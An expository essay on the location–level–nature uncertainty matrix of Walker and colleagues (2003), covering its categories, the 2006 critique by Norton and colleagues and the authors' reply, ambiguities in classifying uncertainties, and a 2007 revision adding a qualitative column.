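# Critiques and inter-analyst reliability of the location–level–nature uncertainty matrix

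## What does the location–level–nature matrix ask an analyst to record?

The uncertainty matrix is a table for sorting the uncertainties in a model-based policy analysis. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues proposed it in *Defining Uncertainty* (2003) for fields such as risk assessment, environmental impact assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which had no shared vocabulary for uncertainty. The analyst labels each uncertainty by location, level and nature. The location is where in the model the uncertainty arises. The level is its degree, on a scale that ends in ignorance. The nature is its origin, which can be lack of knowledge or variability in the thing being studied.

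In this kind of work, policymakers typically want to know what would follow from each of several measures. Analysts build a model of the system concerned, such as a river basin or an airport, run the measures through it, and report the results that bear on the policymakers' goals. Walker and colleagues count a diagram of boxes and lines as a model, as well as a computer program.

Walker and Marchau (2003), in *Dealing With Uncertainty in Policy Analysis and Policymaking*, trace the paper to a session at a conference in The Hague in June 2001. Its seven authors worked at Dutch and Danish institutions and came from different disciplines, each with its own partial typology. They complained that different analysts used different terms for the same kind of uncertainty, and some used one term for several kinds, so anyone who had not taken part in a study could hardly tell what the analysts had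 done. A common typology was meant to fix this and to improve communication with policymakers and stakeholders. The authors hoped these groups would trust scientists more once they understood the kinds of uncertainty. The second aim was to identify and rank the critical uncertainties in a study, so that time and research money would go where they did the most good.

Walker and colleagues define uncertainty as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism". The definition is deliberately very wide. One based on missing information would leave too much out, because uncertainty can persist where information is plentiful, and new findings about a complicated process can reveal unsuspected gaps. They narrow the scope in one respect by taking the modeller's point of view, so a minister's doubts about how to weigh jobs against clean air fall outside the matrix. It is a little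 surprising, then, that Walker (2011), in his farewell lecture at Delft, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, counted the weights that policymakers attach to outcomes among the locations of the 2003 paper, which does not list them.

### Locations

The locations run from a model's boundary to its results. Context is the choice of what to include in the system and how to frame the problem, and an analyst who gets it wrong answers the wrong question. *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (Krayer von Krauss, 2006), the doctoral thesis of one of the matrix's seven authors, describes a project where some stakeholders want every environmental impact studied, while others would accept a study of only the effects on certain endangered species.

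Model uncertainty has two parts. Model structure uncertainty concerns the variables and relationships in the model, since several formulations may be plausible or none may be adequate. Model technical uncertainty comes from the implementation, such as a bug in the code or a hardware fault like the one that caused floating-point errors in an early Pentium processor.

Inputs are the data that describe the current system, such as land-use maps, and the outside forces that drive change in it, such as prices or economic growth. Parameters are the constants inside the model. Some are exact (the number *e*), and others are so well measured that their uncertainty is negligible (the acceleration of gravity at a given place). The uncertain ones are those that analysts fix from earlier experience and those that they calibrate, that is, adjust until the model reproduces a historical record. Walker and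 colleagues describe a trade-off between simple and elaborate models. A simple model with few parameters may fit the record badly, and then its structure is the main source of uncertainty. An elaborate model may fit well even though the record holds too little information to determine all its parameters. An analyst can therefore shift uncertainty from one row of the matrix to another by choosing a different model.

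The last location, model outcome, is the total uncertainty in the results accumulated from all the other locations. Analysts can seldom measure it because policy models mostly extrapolate to situations that do not yet exist.

Later work still uses these rows, though with changes. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), a survey of systems that join software to physical machinery, takes its definitions of input, parameter and outcome uncertainty from the 2003 paper. The Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) built the matrix into its guidance for assessors, but its *Uncertainty location* has different rows: context, data, model, expert judgement and outputs, with inputs and parameters as subdivisions of the model.

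### Levels

The scale of levels has five steps, from determinism (exact knowledge of everything, which nobody attains) to total ignorance (not even knowing that we do not know). An analyst can assign only the three steps in between.

Statistical uncertainty is any uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately. The clearest example is measurement error. Analysts who report only statistical uncertainty assume, usually without saying so, that the relationships in their model are reasonably good and that their calibration data resemble the circumstances in which they apply the model. If either assumption fails, the uncertainty belongs at a deeper level.

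With scenario uncertainty, the analyst can list what might happen but has no credible basis for assigning probabilities. Krayer von Krauss illustrates this with the example of adding antibiotics to animal feed. Scientists knew that bacteria might become resistant and that the drugs would then fail in human patients, but they could not determine how fast or how far resistance would spread.

Under recognised ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The analyst knows that the mechanisms are poorly understood and that the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. Krayer von Krauss gives the example of estimating the costs of mad cow disease in Britain in 1986, the year of the first diagnoses. There were no historical data, scientists did not understand how cattle contracted the disease, and it took them about ten more years to establish that it could pass to humans.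 No assessor could have claimed to have thought of every consequence. Research can reduce some ignorance of this kind. Walker and colleagues use the term "indeterminacy" for ignorance that research cannot reduce.

### Natures

Epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge, and more research may reduce it, while variability comes from inherent variation in what we study. Walker and colleagues list four sources of variability: the randomness of natural processes, the behaviour of individuals, the dynamics of societies and economies, and technological surprise. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next throw because of variability. If the coin may be biased, that person also has epistemic uncertainty about how often it lands heads.

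The authors did not think the line was easy to draw, and they cite Baecher and Christian's view that the distinction often remains "a matter of convenience and judgement". More recently, *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) has treated the boundary as something the analyst chooses.

### One row filled in

The matrix has a row for each location of uncertainty, three columns for its level and two for its nature. It has no column for determinism, which is never reached, or for total ignorance, which an analyst could not report. One input may have several uncertainties, so Walker and colleagues suggest numbering them and writing the numbers in the cells.

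Krayer von Krauss gives the example of an experiment to measure average annual rainfall at some place. A researcher might report 30 mm a year plus or minus 4 mm, with 95% confidence. The figure is uncertain because the rain gauge may be inaccurate, the researcher may misread it, and rainfall differs from year to year. Krayer von Krauss classes the first two sources as epistemic, because better gauges and more careful readings would reduce them, and the third as variability (he uses the word "stochastic"), because no instrument can reduce it. He does not place the example in a row of the matrix. If the rainfall figure is used in a flood model, for example, it belongs under inputs, and the confidence interval makes its level statistical.

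| Location | Level: statistical | Level: scenario | Level: recognised ignorance | Nature: epistemic | Nature: variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | | | | | |
| Model structure | | | | | |
| Technical model | | | | | |
| Inputs (annual rainfall) | 1, 2, 3 | | | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Parameters | | | | | |
| Model outcome | | | | | |

The tags in this row depend on which quantity the model requires. If it requires next year's rainfall, the third tag is right, since no record of past years will remove the doubt. If it requires the long-run average, which the experiment set out to measure, more years of record do narrow the estimate, at least in a stable climate, so part of the third uncertainty behaves like lack of knowledge. The level can change too. If the flood model has to run fifty years ahead, under a climate for which nobody can defend a probability distribution, some of the uncertainty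 about rainfall belongs in the scenario column. Walker and colleagues expect that one input may have both a statistical part and a scenario part, and they warn that a completed matrix describes an issue only at a particular time.

### What a decision maker should learn from the tags

The level indicates how precisely an uncertainty can be expressed. Krayer von Krauss argues that analysts who express scenario uncertainty or ignorance in statistical terms risk conveying "a pretence of high certainty", and he recommends describing these deeper levels in words instead. A decision maker who sees a mark under recognised ignorance should distrust any error bar on that part of the analysis.

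The level of uncertainty should also affect the choice of plan. Walker and colleagues borrow a contrast between Captain Cook, who could chart his course around the globe years in advance, and Lewis and Clark, who knew that they would meet forks in the road as they crossed unexplored country, but not when or of what kind. Planners facing great uncertainty need robust plans, which succeed in a variety of futures, or adaptive plans, which are easy to change along the way.

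In his farewell lecture, Walker matched the levels to methods, though he now counted four levels, starting with one at which uncertainty hardly matters. Ordinary statistics works well where analysts know the probabilities. His example is a New York fire department project from the early 1970s, which used alarm records from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of the calls from each street alarm box in the Bronx would be structural fires. It predicted under 0.5% for one box and almost 32% for another three blocks away on the same street. In 1970 the first had no structural fires and the second had 25, from about the same number of alarms. The department could therefore send fewer engines to the first box. Walker adds that the policy worked because the pattern of alarms was stable, and would have done badly if the pattern had changed from year to year. His opposite case is the financial crisis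 of 2008, where he thought Alan Greenspan had used methods suited to known probabilities on a problem of the deepest level.

The nature tag helps an analyst judge whether more research would reduce the uncertainty. Where epistemic uncertainty dominates, further study may reduce it. Where variability dominates, Krayer von Krauss expects little from further study and suggests carrying out the policy adaptively, with adjustments as events unfold. But epistemic uncertainty is not always soon reducible. Krayer von Krauss's own definition includes inherent limits to knowing, and Walker and colleagues note that research can increase uncertainty by revealing complications. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) classes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, yet predicts that it will persist for as long as developers build AI in the present way. A decision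 maker who waits for more research because of the tag alone may therefore face a long delay.

The location tells an analyst where to look for uncertainty. Walker and Marchau describe a case that shows why this matters, although they do not put it into the matrix. In 1995 the Dutch parliament capped Schiphol airport at 44 million passengers a year, a limit that was supposed to be ample until at least 2015. The forecasters had assumed that passenger numbers depended directly on national income, and the 44 million came from the highest of their three income scenarios. By 1999 income had grown roughly as in the lowest scenario, but passenger traffic had exceeded the forecast from the highest. Transfer traffic had grown as KLM made Schiphol its hub, an alliance with Northwest Airlines had brought in more passengers, and European liberalisation had lowered fares. In the terms of the matrix, the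 forecasters had recorded scenario uncertainty about an input but none about the model structure, which was where the error lay. An empty row for model structure might have prompted somebody to question it.

The matrix alone cannot rank uncertainties by importance. Walker and colleagues concede that ignorance about a minor component may be irrelevant, and that a separate sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the results move when one element changes, is needed to show which uncertainties matter. The second of their two aims therefore requires this further tool, while the tags alone must achieve the first, better communication.

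They propose using the matrix while framing the problem, as a checklist during the analysis, and again in peer review, where a second party fills it in afresh to find what the first overlooked. But a reviewer who marks a different cell may have caught an oversight or may have understood the column headings differently. The categories may not be distinct enough for a mark in one cell to exclude the others, and Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, found the definitions of the levels too imprecise. Different people may also apply even well-defined categories differently. Krayer von Krauss presented the scheme to experts on genetically modified crops and reports that they did not use its concepts consistently.

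## Are the categories defined precisely enough to apply?

Norton and colleagues (2006) agreed that policy analysis needed a common framework for uncertainty, but they did not think the matrix supplied one. Six of its seven proposers replied in the same issue of the *Integrated Assessment Journal*. In *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) conceded several points and defended the matrix on the others, mostly by arguing that its purpose was modest.

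### The words "uncertainty" and "ignorance"

The critics start with the word "uncertainty", which some writers use for the doubt a person feels and others for whatever gives rise to doubt, such as imprecise measurement or randomness. Some writers in the second group, including Walker and colleagues, count ignorance as its extreme form. For example, if a rain gauge reads too low and nobody suspects it, the rainfall figure is uncertain only in the second sense. Norton and colleagues doubt that clearer writing would solve this, because each discipline has built its own meaning deep into its work. They think readers cannot understand "location", "level" and "nature" without a prior discussion of what uncertainty covers.

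They also question complete determinism as an ideal. People exaggerate or play down their uncertainty, sometimes deliberately, and a social scientist would want to know when and why. An analyst who measures all uncertainty by its distance from perfect knowledge has little reason to ask. Walker and colleagues had warned that values and biases affect an analyst's choices, but their matrix has no column for these, while the Dutch environmental assessment agency's version does.

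Krayer von Krauss and colleagues accept that the field disagrees about its key terms. They reply that the matrix was meant to solve another problem, which was that writers used terms such as "ignorance", "model uncertainty" and "natural variability" without explaining how they relate. In the matrix, ignorance is a level, model uncertainty is a location and natural variability is a nature, so a single doubt can involve all three. This is an improvement over a flat list of types. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues say they left the definitions broad on purpose, so that each discipline could keep its local meanings.

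Some of those local meanings contradict the matrix. The detailed volume of the *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003), the Dutch agency's handbook, has a glossary meant to reduce confusion over terms, which gives two accounts of "ignorance". Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz use the word for every gap in knowledge beyond inexact and unreliable data, including the anomalies that experimenters dismiss as insignificant. Marjolein van Asselt, who later helped to write the 2003 matrix paper, uses "reducible ignorance" for processes that nobody yet observes or imagines, though somebody probably will. In the matrix, a process that nobody has imagined belongs to total ignorance, which has no column. Walker and colleagues use "reducible ignorance" for gaps that further research may close, at least some of which an analyst can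 recognise.

"Indeterminacy" is a worse case because its definitions conflict. Walker and colleagues use it for ignorance that persists because no research can reveal the essential relationships. In van Asselt's typology, it applies to processes whose principles and laws we understand but whose course we can never fully predict. A chaotic system with known equations is therefore indeterminate by her definition but not by theirs. If researchers close to the matrix used these words in conflicting senses, analysts from unrelated disciplines are unlikely to agree on one. This objection still stands, and the reply nearly concedes it.

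### The scale of levels

Of the three dimensions, only level is ranked. Norton and colleagues argue that this ranking breaks down if uncertainty is a state of confidence, because someone can be certain and wrong. A person unaware of their own ignorance may feel no doubt, so a confidence scale would place them next to someone who knows everything, while the matrix puts the two at opposite ends.

Krayer von Krauss and colleagues answer this objection only with their general defence of broad definitions. The 2003 paper contains a better answer. It defines uncertainty as a departure from determinism, which does not depend on how anyone feels, and it ranks the three levels an analyst can assign by how much the analyst can say about the possible outcomes. The critics' difficulty also arises mainly at the far end of the scale, which has no column. The objection is therefore a weak criticism of the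 columns themselves, although it is a fair warning to anyone who reads a level tag as a report of the analyst's confidence.

Their complaint about "statistical uncertainty" is more serious. If the term means uncertainty that analysts can quantify, it overlooks methods that are quantitative but not statistical, or only partly so. The simplest is a pair of bounds, which divides values into possible and impossible. A rough set adds a middle class of doubtful values. A fuzzy set grades values continuously from possible to impossible. Histograms come next and give relative frequencies, followed by probability density functions, which are curves that spread probability over all the values a quantity might take.

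The methods also do not fall into a neat order from crude to refined. Norton and colleagues compare two ways of describing a group of uncertain quantities. A statistician gives their means and a covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how far they vary together. Someone who works with bounds gives an ellipsoid that contains every possible combination of values *x*, with centre *c* and a matrix *P*, so that (*x* − *c*)ᵀ*P*⁻¹(*x* − *c*) ≤ 1. Both descriptions consist of a central point and a matrix, but they support different inferences. *P* is an upper limit on the covariance, whereas a covariance sets no bounds on the values.

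Suppose a hydrologist knows only that a year's rainfall at some place lies between 26 and 34 mm. No possible value is more than 4 mm from 30, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 4 mm. A colleague who knows only that the mean is 30 mm and the standard deviation 4 mm cannot give an upper limit for the wettest year. Each knows something the other does not, and a single scale of levels cannot show this.

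Norton and colleagues point out that even a full probability curve usually leaves out the number of samples it was fitted to, which may matter a great deal when there were few. A verbal description is harder to use in a model, but it can include as many such details as the analyst likes.

The hydrologist's bounds on rainfall don't fit clearly into the matrix because they give a continuum of outcomes without probabilities. Scenario uncertainty seems to include them, since it covers ranges of outcomes without probabilities. But Walker and colleagues also draw the boundary between statistical and scenario uncertainty where a continuum of outcomes with probabilities changes to a set of discrete possibilities, and the bounds match neither description.

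Krayer von Krauss and colleagues do not address this point. The Dutch handbook had already settled part of it. Its matrix labels the statistical column as a range plus a chance and the scenario column as a range treated as a "what-if" option, so bounds count as scenario uncertainty. Fuzzy sets still have no obvious place, because they grade the possible values, unlike a what-if list, but the grades are not probabilities. A sentence or two of further definition would probably resolve this part of the objection.

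### From a class to a method

Norton and colleagues also complain that analysts who have classified an uncertainty do not know what to do next. The 2003 paper does not connect the classes with methods for estimating uncertainty or with the types of situation in which people use models. They consider a classification of limited practical use without some way, "however crude", to follow it up. They accept that the matrix may deepen people's understanding of what uncertainty consists of, but no more than the many earlier taxonomies did.

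In reply, Krayer von Krauss and colleagues distinguish four tasks: identifying and communicating uncertainty, working out how it propagates through a model's calculations, assessing whether the knowledge is good enough for the case, and judging what the uncertainty implies for the decision. They say the matrix is mainly for the first task, and that its major uses are consciousness-raising, reflection and communication, "not suggesting how uncertainty assessment should be carried out". This is narrower than the 2003 aims, which also included ranking the critical uncertainties.

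Krayer von Krauss and colleagues give a reason for doing the first task by itself. They believe that without an integrated framework, practitioners fall back on one of the partial classifications and overlook whatever it leaves out. This is plausible, but they don't compare analysts who worked with and without the matrix.

They refer the critics to the Dutch handbook for methods. Van der Sluijs, Janssen and colleagues (2004) compiled its tool catalogue, another volume of the *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*. The catalogue describes nine tools and includes a version of the matrix with suitable methods listed in its cells, which provides the link that the critics wanted, though outside the 2003 paper. Janssen, Petersen and colleagues report in *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties* that the agency made the guidance part of its quality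 assurance system. The website NUSAP net announced a revised edition of the guidance in 2014, after a decade of use.

The level tag helps a good deal in choosing a tool for uncertainty in data and model inputs. If that uncertainty is statistical, the catalogue's options include error-propagation formulas and Monte Carlo analysis, in which the analyst runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. If it is scenario uncertainty, the options are scenario analysis and expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements. For hardware and software faults, the level tag makes no difference, because the catalogue has the same two entries, sensitivity analysis and quality assurance, at all three levels. In the context row, quality assurance and expert elicitation appear at every level.

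Van der Sluijs and colleagues themselves warn against reading the catalogue's table too strictly. They mention, for example, that an analyst can include rival model structures in a Monte Carlo analysis by adding a switch that randomly picks one set of equations for each run, perhaps with equal probability. But this assigns probabilities to the rival structures. If the analyst had tagged the structure as scenario uncertainty because no such probabilities were credible, the method would contradict the tag. The Dutch handbook gives analysts the methods that critics said were missing, but it does not show that the tags determine which method to use.

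The last general objection concerns interactions between uncertainties. Norton and colleagues worry that sorting uncertainties into separate boxes encourages people to assume, often without noticing, that their effects add up. For example, suppose a risk is the product of exposure to a chemical and its effect per unit of exposure, and that each may be twice its best estimate. Either error alone would raise the risk by 100%. Adding the two gives an increase of 200%, or three times the estimated risk, but if both errors occur, the risk is four times the estimate. Uncertainties can also offset one another.

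Krayer von Krauss and colleagues agree entirely, and they admit that tracing the influence of the qualitative kinds remains difficult. The matrix does not require effects to be additive, since nobody sums its cells, but it has no place to record that uncertainties 1 and 2 multiply each other. This limitation does little harm if the matrix serves as a checklist, but it matters if somebody uses it to decide where to spend research money. Norton and colleagues add that in some models the shares of inputs and parameters cannot be separated at all.

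### Loose terms among the locations

The critics view the location dimension most favorably and credit the matrix with being specific about where in a model uncertainty arises, but they think two of the dimension's terms need more care.

The term "controllable" is used in two senses. Walker and colleagues call an input controllable if the decision maker can influence its value. Norton and colleagues use the word as control engineers do, for whether the inputs can steer the model's internal state and hence its outputs, which depends on the model as much as on the inputs. For instance, a fuel tax is controllable in the first sense because a ministry can set it, but changing the tax may barely affect the traffic in the model.

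The other term is "model structure". Norton and colleagues distinguish how well a model predicts from how well it explains. Comparison with independent observations measures how well it predicts, but judging how well it explains also takes background knowledge. In their example, a model relates river flow to rainfall, and the person calibrating it has to realise that melting snow may also contribute. A model without snow might match the flow record well and still misrepresent the process. Two analysts could reasonably tag its structure differently without either being wrong about the river, one as statistical uncertainty because the errors are small and well measured, and the other as scenario uncertainty because nobody knows how the model will perform when the snow disappears. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues do not comment on either term, and both of Norton and colleagues' points seem sound.

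### Where does a policy goal belong?

Krayer von Krauss and colleagues consider the criticism that the matrix leaves out important sources of uncertainty to be perhaps the most serious. Norton and colleagues attribute the omission to the modeller's point of view, which misses what happens before and after the model runs. Before the run, somebody has to translate goals into decision criteria and then into observable quantities. Afterwards, techniques such as cost-benefit analysis combine a decision maker's preferences about the predicted outcomes into one ranking.

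Krayer von Krauss and colleagues do not answer the point about combining preferences, which the 2003 paper had put outside its scope. The matrix does omit this source of uncertainty, but it was never meant to include it.

They do dispute the point about goals, and their argument is a useful test of the definitions. Walker and colleagues mention "ensure traffic safety" as a typical unquantified goal. An analyst has to choose a criterion for it, such as deaths per year or serious injuries per kilometre travelled, and then find data, such as police records. The choice of criterion can change the advice, since a policy that prevents deaths may do little about injuries. An analyst who is unsure whether deaths per year is a good stand-in for safety must then decide which row of the matrix that doubt belongs in.

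Norton and colleagues would say that the matrix has no row for the uncertainty that comes from translating a qualitative description into quantities. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues put it under model structure. They argue that anyone who makes this translation assumes that the description and the quantities are equivalent, and that the uncertainty about the model's structure depends on how far that is true. They also assign extrapolation, which the critics raised, to existing rows.

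In their 2003 paper, Walker and colleagues say that a model's context determines which outcomes of interest it should estimate. Choosing deaths per year is choosing an outcome of interest, which suggests that the choice belongs in yet another row, context. But they also say that uncertainty about model structure extends to the system's boundary and the definitions of variables, which gives the 2006 reply some support. In the Dutch handbook, van der Sluijs and colleagues instead assign problem framing to context and indicators to outputs, and note that choices about context also show up in the other rows. In the agency's shorter checklist, as Janssen and colleagues describe it, selecting indicators is a separate step from mapping uncertainties, with its own questions about whether scientists and society support the choice.

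Part of this disagreement arises because the example combines several steps in one phrase. If police records miss some accidents, that is a doubt about data, which most analysts would presumably put under inputs. Separating the steps removes some of the disagreement, but the doubt about the criterion itself remains. The same group of authors gave grounds for tagging that doubt in two different ways within three years.

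The choice of row also affects which tools the catalogue lists. If the analyst calls the doubt a scenario uncertainty about context, the options include involving stakeholders, who might well have views on whether deaths or injuries matter more. If he calls it a scenario uncertainty about model structure, the options are scenario analysis and running several models. Stakeholder involvement is then listed only in the catalogue's two extra columns, which cover the quality of the knowledge base and value-laden choices.

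Krayer von Krauss and colleagues conclude that the critics' examples show a need for more precise, agreed definitions, not a gap in the matrix. They are probably right, but the categories can accommodate the goal example because they are broad, and that breadth also leaves it unclear where the example belongs. It supports the claim that the matrix is comprehensive but undermines the claim that it provides a common language. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues acknowledge that the flexibility of their definitions "makes it difficult to apply their conceptual framework consistently", at least in the short term. In their own work with experts on genetically modified crops, they had seen a wide spread of opinion and could not easily tell whether the experts disagreed about the crops or about what the terms meant.

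They suggest asking experts to justify their opinions, which they expect to help "to some extent". The Dutch handbook already had a form for this, in which the analyst describes each source of uncertainty, explains its location, level and nature, and justifies a rating of its importance from A (crucial) to C (medium).

The dispute over goals gives some idea of what such a form can do, because both sides gave their reasons. Norton and colleagues regard the translation of goals as something that happens before anyone applies a model, while Krayer von Krauss and colleagues regard it as an assumption built into the model. Their explanations show that they agree about the doubt and disagree about where a model begins. A reader with only the two completed tables would find a mark under model structure in one and nothing in the other, and might suppose that somebody had overlooked a problem. One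 example from a published quarrel, in which each side had a motive to read the definitions its own way, is not enough to establish how often this happens. But it does suggest that written reasons can reveal a disagreement about words without removing it, and that a reader comparing two analysts' tables will need the reasons as well as the tags.

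## Can one uncertainty belong in several cells, and do revised matrices prevent it?

The traffic-safety criterion is one of many uncertainties that fit more than one row. Walker and colleagues expected analysts to find several forms of uncertainty at a single location, and they warned that dividing these up "will not always be clear or unambiguous". Often an analyst has grouped several uncertainties together, and numbering them separately gives each its own tags. A single uncertainty that meets two definitions is harder to classify, because its tag depends on which definition the analyst applies.

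### Several marks that do no harm

Walker and colleagues borrow an example from a 1990 book by Morgan and Henrion. Hospital records could give a precise distribution of the weights of all the babies born in Washington, D.C., in 2000, but nobody could work out a particular baby's weight from that distribution. That uncertainty is due to variability. Someone who had seen only a few of the records would also be unsure of the average weight, and that uncertainty is epistemic because the remaining records would remove it. A row for "birth weights in 2000" could therefore be marked under both natures, but one mark would refer to a particular baby's weight and the other to the average, and the uncertainty about each has only one nature.

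By design, the model outcome row combines the uncertainties recorded in the other rows. A reader who counts marks to judge how uncertain a study is will therefore count some uncertainties twice, but this is easy to avoid.

The level of the total uncertainty is harder to assign. A traffic model might have a small statistical error in its road counts but only a set of scenarios for the price of fuel. The total does not automatically take the deeper level, because fuel prices may have little effect on the outcome. Two analysts who agree on every other row might therefore assign the outcome different levels until a sensitivity analysis shows how much fuel prices matter.

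### Locations with overlapping definitions

Walker and colleagues' definitions of context and inputs both cover the outside world. Context includes uncertainty about the external economic, environmental, political, social and technological situation. Inputs include uncertainty about which external forces drive change in the system and how strong those forces are. In an airport forecast, national income is part of the economic situation and also drives passenger numbers.

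A simple convention would settle this case. If the model has a variable for national income, uncertainty about its value goes under inputs, and context covers only uncertainty about what to include in the model. Walker and colleagues come close to this convention in a diagram that shows an input crossing the system boundary.

The convention does not help with factors that the modellers left out. The Schiphol forecasters tied passenger numbers to national income and so missed the effect of European liberalisation on fares. An analyst could locate this omission in the context, because liberalisation was part of the political situation and the forecasters drew the boundary too tightly. But Walker and colleagues put doubt about which driving forces are relevant under inputs, and they extend model structure uncertainty to the system's boundary and the relationships among its variables. The omission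 therefore meets all three definitions. It can't usefully be split up, because the only question is whether liberalisation affects passenger numbers.

Smaller overlaps occur around the model itself. Walker and colleagues let the analyst treat a mathematical function for seasonal rainfall as either part of the model's structure or an external input. They also place the choice of mathematical algorithms under model structure and errors in algorithm design under technical uncertainty. A modeller who solves an equation by a crude method to save computing time has made no error, but the results are less accurate, and it is not obvious which of the two rows to mark.

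Calibrated parameters raise a different problem, because an uncertainty can move to another row when the model changes. Suppose a river's flow *Q* comes from rain *R* and snowmelt *S*, and snowmelt was exactly half of rainfall in every year on record. An analyst who ignores snow fits the model *Q* = *aR* and finds that *a* = 0.6 matches the record perfectly. A colleague uses *Q* = *aR* + *bS*. Since *S* = *R*/2 throughout the record, this becomes *Q* = (*a* + *b*/2)*R*, and any pair of values with *a* + *b*/2 = 0.6 matches equally well, such as *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.4 or *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8.

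Neither analyst knows how much of the river's water comes from snow. This is a doubt about structure in the simple model, because a variable may be missing, and a doubt about parameters in the larger one. Each tag is correct for its model, but a reader who compared the two matrices might think the analysts had found different problems. The choice of model also affects the advice. If the snow disappears, the simple model predicts a flow of 0.6*R*, while the larger one predicts 0.4*R* or 0.2*R*, depending on the pair.

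Walker and colleagues recommend testing such a model on a second data set, and here a few years with unusually little snow would settle the question. They add that some error usually remains after a good calibration, and that modellers tend to treat it as another parameter. This remaining error may well include structural errors, which are then placed in the wrong row of the matrix.

### Levels that repeat the nature

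Reducible and irreducible ignorance differ in whether research can help, which is nearly the same test that separates the two natures of uncertainty. An analyst who calls something irreducible ignorance therefore seems to have already classified its nature.

The two distinctions differ slightly, because an uncertainty can come from lack of knowledge and still be impossible to reduce through research. Nobody measured how many millimetres of rain fell on a given village in the year 1400, and no research will recover the exact figure. The amount no longer varies, so the uncertainty comes entirely from lack of knowledge and is epistemic under the 2003 definitions, which classify by cause. But the tag should also show a decision maker whether to pay for research, so an analyst might reasonably choose variability. The matrix has a single undivided column for recognised ignorance, so this overlap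 seldom shows in a finished table. It causes problems later if someone takes "epistemic" to mean that research will help.

Technological surprise is harder to classify. Walker and colleagues list it as a source of variability, and it covers both breakthroughs and the unexpected side effects of technologies. But "surprise" also suggests ignorance, since nobody can list in advance the outcomes that will surprise them. The two labels don't in themselves conflict, because ignorance is a level, variability is a nature, and Walker and colleagues say variability can occur at any level.

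Side effects fit poorly on the list for variability. Suppose a pesticide already on sale harms bees, and nobody has checked. Whether it does is a fixed fact about the chemical that a laboratory could establish, so the uncertainty is epistemic by definition. A breakthrough that nobody has made yet is a better candidate for variability. An analyst assessing a new chemical would find side effects listed under variability even though the definition makes them epistemic. Walker and colleagues know that the two natures are hard to tell apart, but they still want analysts to try, because the political process may depend on the answer.

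### Effects that nobody can separate

Norton and colleagues raise a deeper problem with the rows. In a non-linear model, whose outputs do not change in proportion to its inputs and parameters, the effects of the two may be impossible to separate. An analyst then cannot tell how much of the total uncertainty comes from the inputs and how much from the parameters, the structure and the numerical solution.

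For example, suppose analysts predict that a river will peak half a metre below the top of a dike that protects a town. If they have underestimated the water arriving from upstream, the river will peak 0.3 m higher than predicted. It will also peak 0.3 m higher if they have underestimated the roughness of the river bed, which slows the water and makes it deeper. Either error alone leaves the town dry, but the two together raise the river by about 0.6 m and flood the town. Nobody can say what share of the damage each error caused, because correcting either one would prevent all of it.

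In this example, analysts can still label the discharge an input and the roughness a parameter, but they cannot divide the outcome among the rows to decide where research would do most good. Norton and colleagues conclude that analysts must trace how uncertainties propagate in each specific case. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues accept this and ask those who develop the framework further to take the "inextricable linkages" into account.

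Calibration can make one fault appear in two rows of the matrix, even in a linear model. Suppose half of the rain falling on a valley reaches the river, and the rain gauge reads 10% low. In a year with 100 units of rain, the river carries 50 and the gauge shows 90. Calibrating on this record gives a runoff coefficient of 50/90, or about 0.56, instead of 0.5. While the old gauge stays in use, the two errors cancel and the forecasts are right. Once an accurate gauge replaces it, the forecasts are 11% too high. An analyst who inspects the gauge will report an uncertain input, and one who inspects the coefficient will report an uncertain parameter, although both have found the same fault. They should mark both rows and note that the marks are linked.

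### Extrapolation

Extrapolation involves more rows than any other example in the 2006 exchange. Norton and colleagues want analysts to distinguish how well a model approximates reality from the uncertainty of applying it beyond the conditions it was calibrated for. Evaluating that uncertainty requires either experiments over a wider range of conditions or an untested assumption that the system will keep behaving regularly. Experiments may be impossible if the system is hard to observe, like groundwater, or does not exist yet, like a future climate.

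Norton and colleagues treated such untested assumptions as a source of uncertainty that the matrix misses. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues replied that a study built on them could, depending on the case, have scenario uncertainty in the model structure, the inputs and the parameters, "and therefore also the model outcomes". One source of uncertainty can thus belong in four rows of the matrix.

Some of this overlap is harmless. If a forecaster applies the river model to a climate fifty years ahead, future rainfall is an uncertain input, and nobody is likely to confuse that with uncertainty about whether the model has the right variables. The outcome is also marked as uncertain because it depends on the rainfall.

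The line between structure and parameters is less clear. Walker and colleagues define parameters as constants that supposedly stay the same within the chosen context and scenario. Suppose that drier soil in the new climate absorbs more water, so less of the rain reaches the river. One analyst may call this a parameter uncertainty because the runoff coefficient has the wrong value for the new climate. Another may call it a structural uncertainty because the model lacks an equation linking runoff to the state of the soil. Both are describing the same gap in knowledge about the soil. The reply does establish that extrapolation has a place in the matrix, but only by allowing it in almost any cell.

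### A column for qualitative uncertainty

Van der Sluijs, one of the matrix's seven proposers, helped to revise it soon after this exchange. *Uncertainty in the environmental modelling process* (Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2007) was written for people who use models to manage water, for instance under the European Union's Water Framework Directive. It reviewed fourteen methods of handling uncertainty, including the matrix.

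Refsgaard and colleagues say they changed the 2003 matrix to match a taxonomy of imperfect knowledge by Brown, one of the three critics of 2006, so that each column shows the terms in which an analyst can best describe an uncertainty. They do not attack the 2003 version. Brown's taxonomy first sets aside people who are unaware that their knowledge is imperfect. It then classifies everyone else mainly by whether they know all the possible outcomes. If they also know all the probabilities, the uncertainty is statistical. If they know the outcomes but none of the probabilities, they have to rely on scenarios. If they cannot name the outcomes, they are in recognised ignorance. Refsgaard and colleagues add a column for qualitative uncertainty, for cases where nobody can give indisputable probabilities but people can still judge how plausible each outcome is or how convincing the evidence for it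 is.

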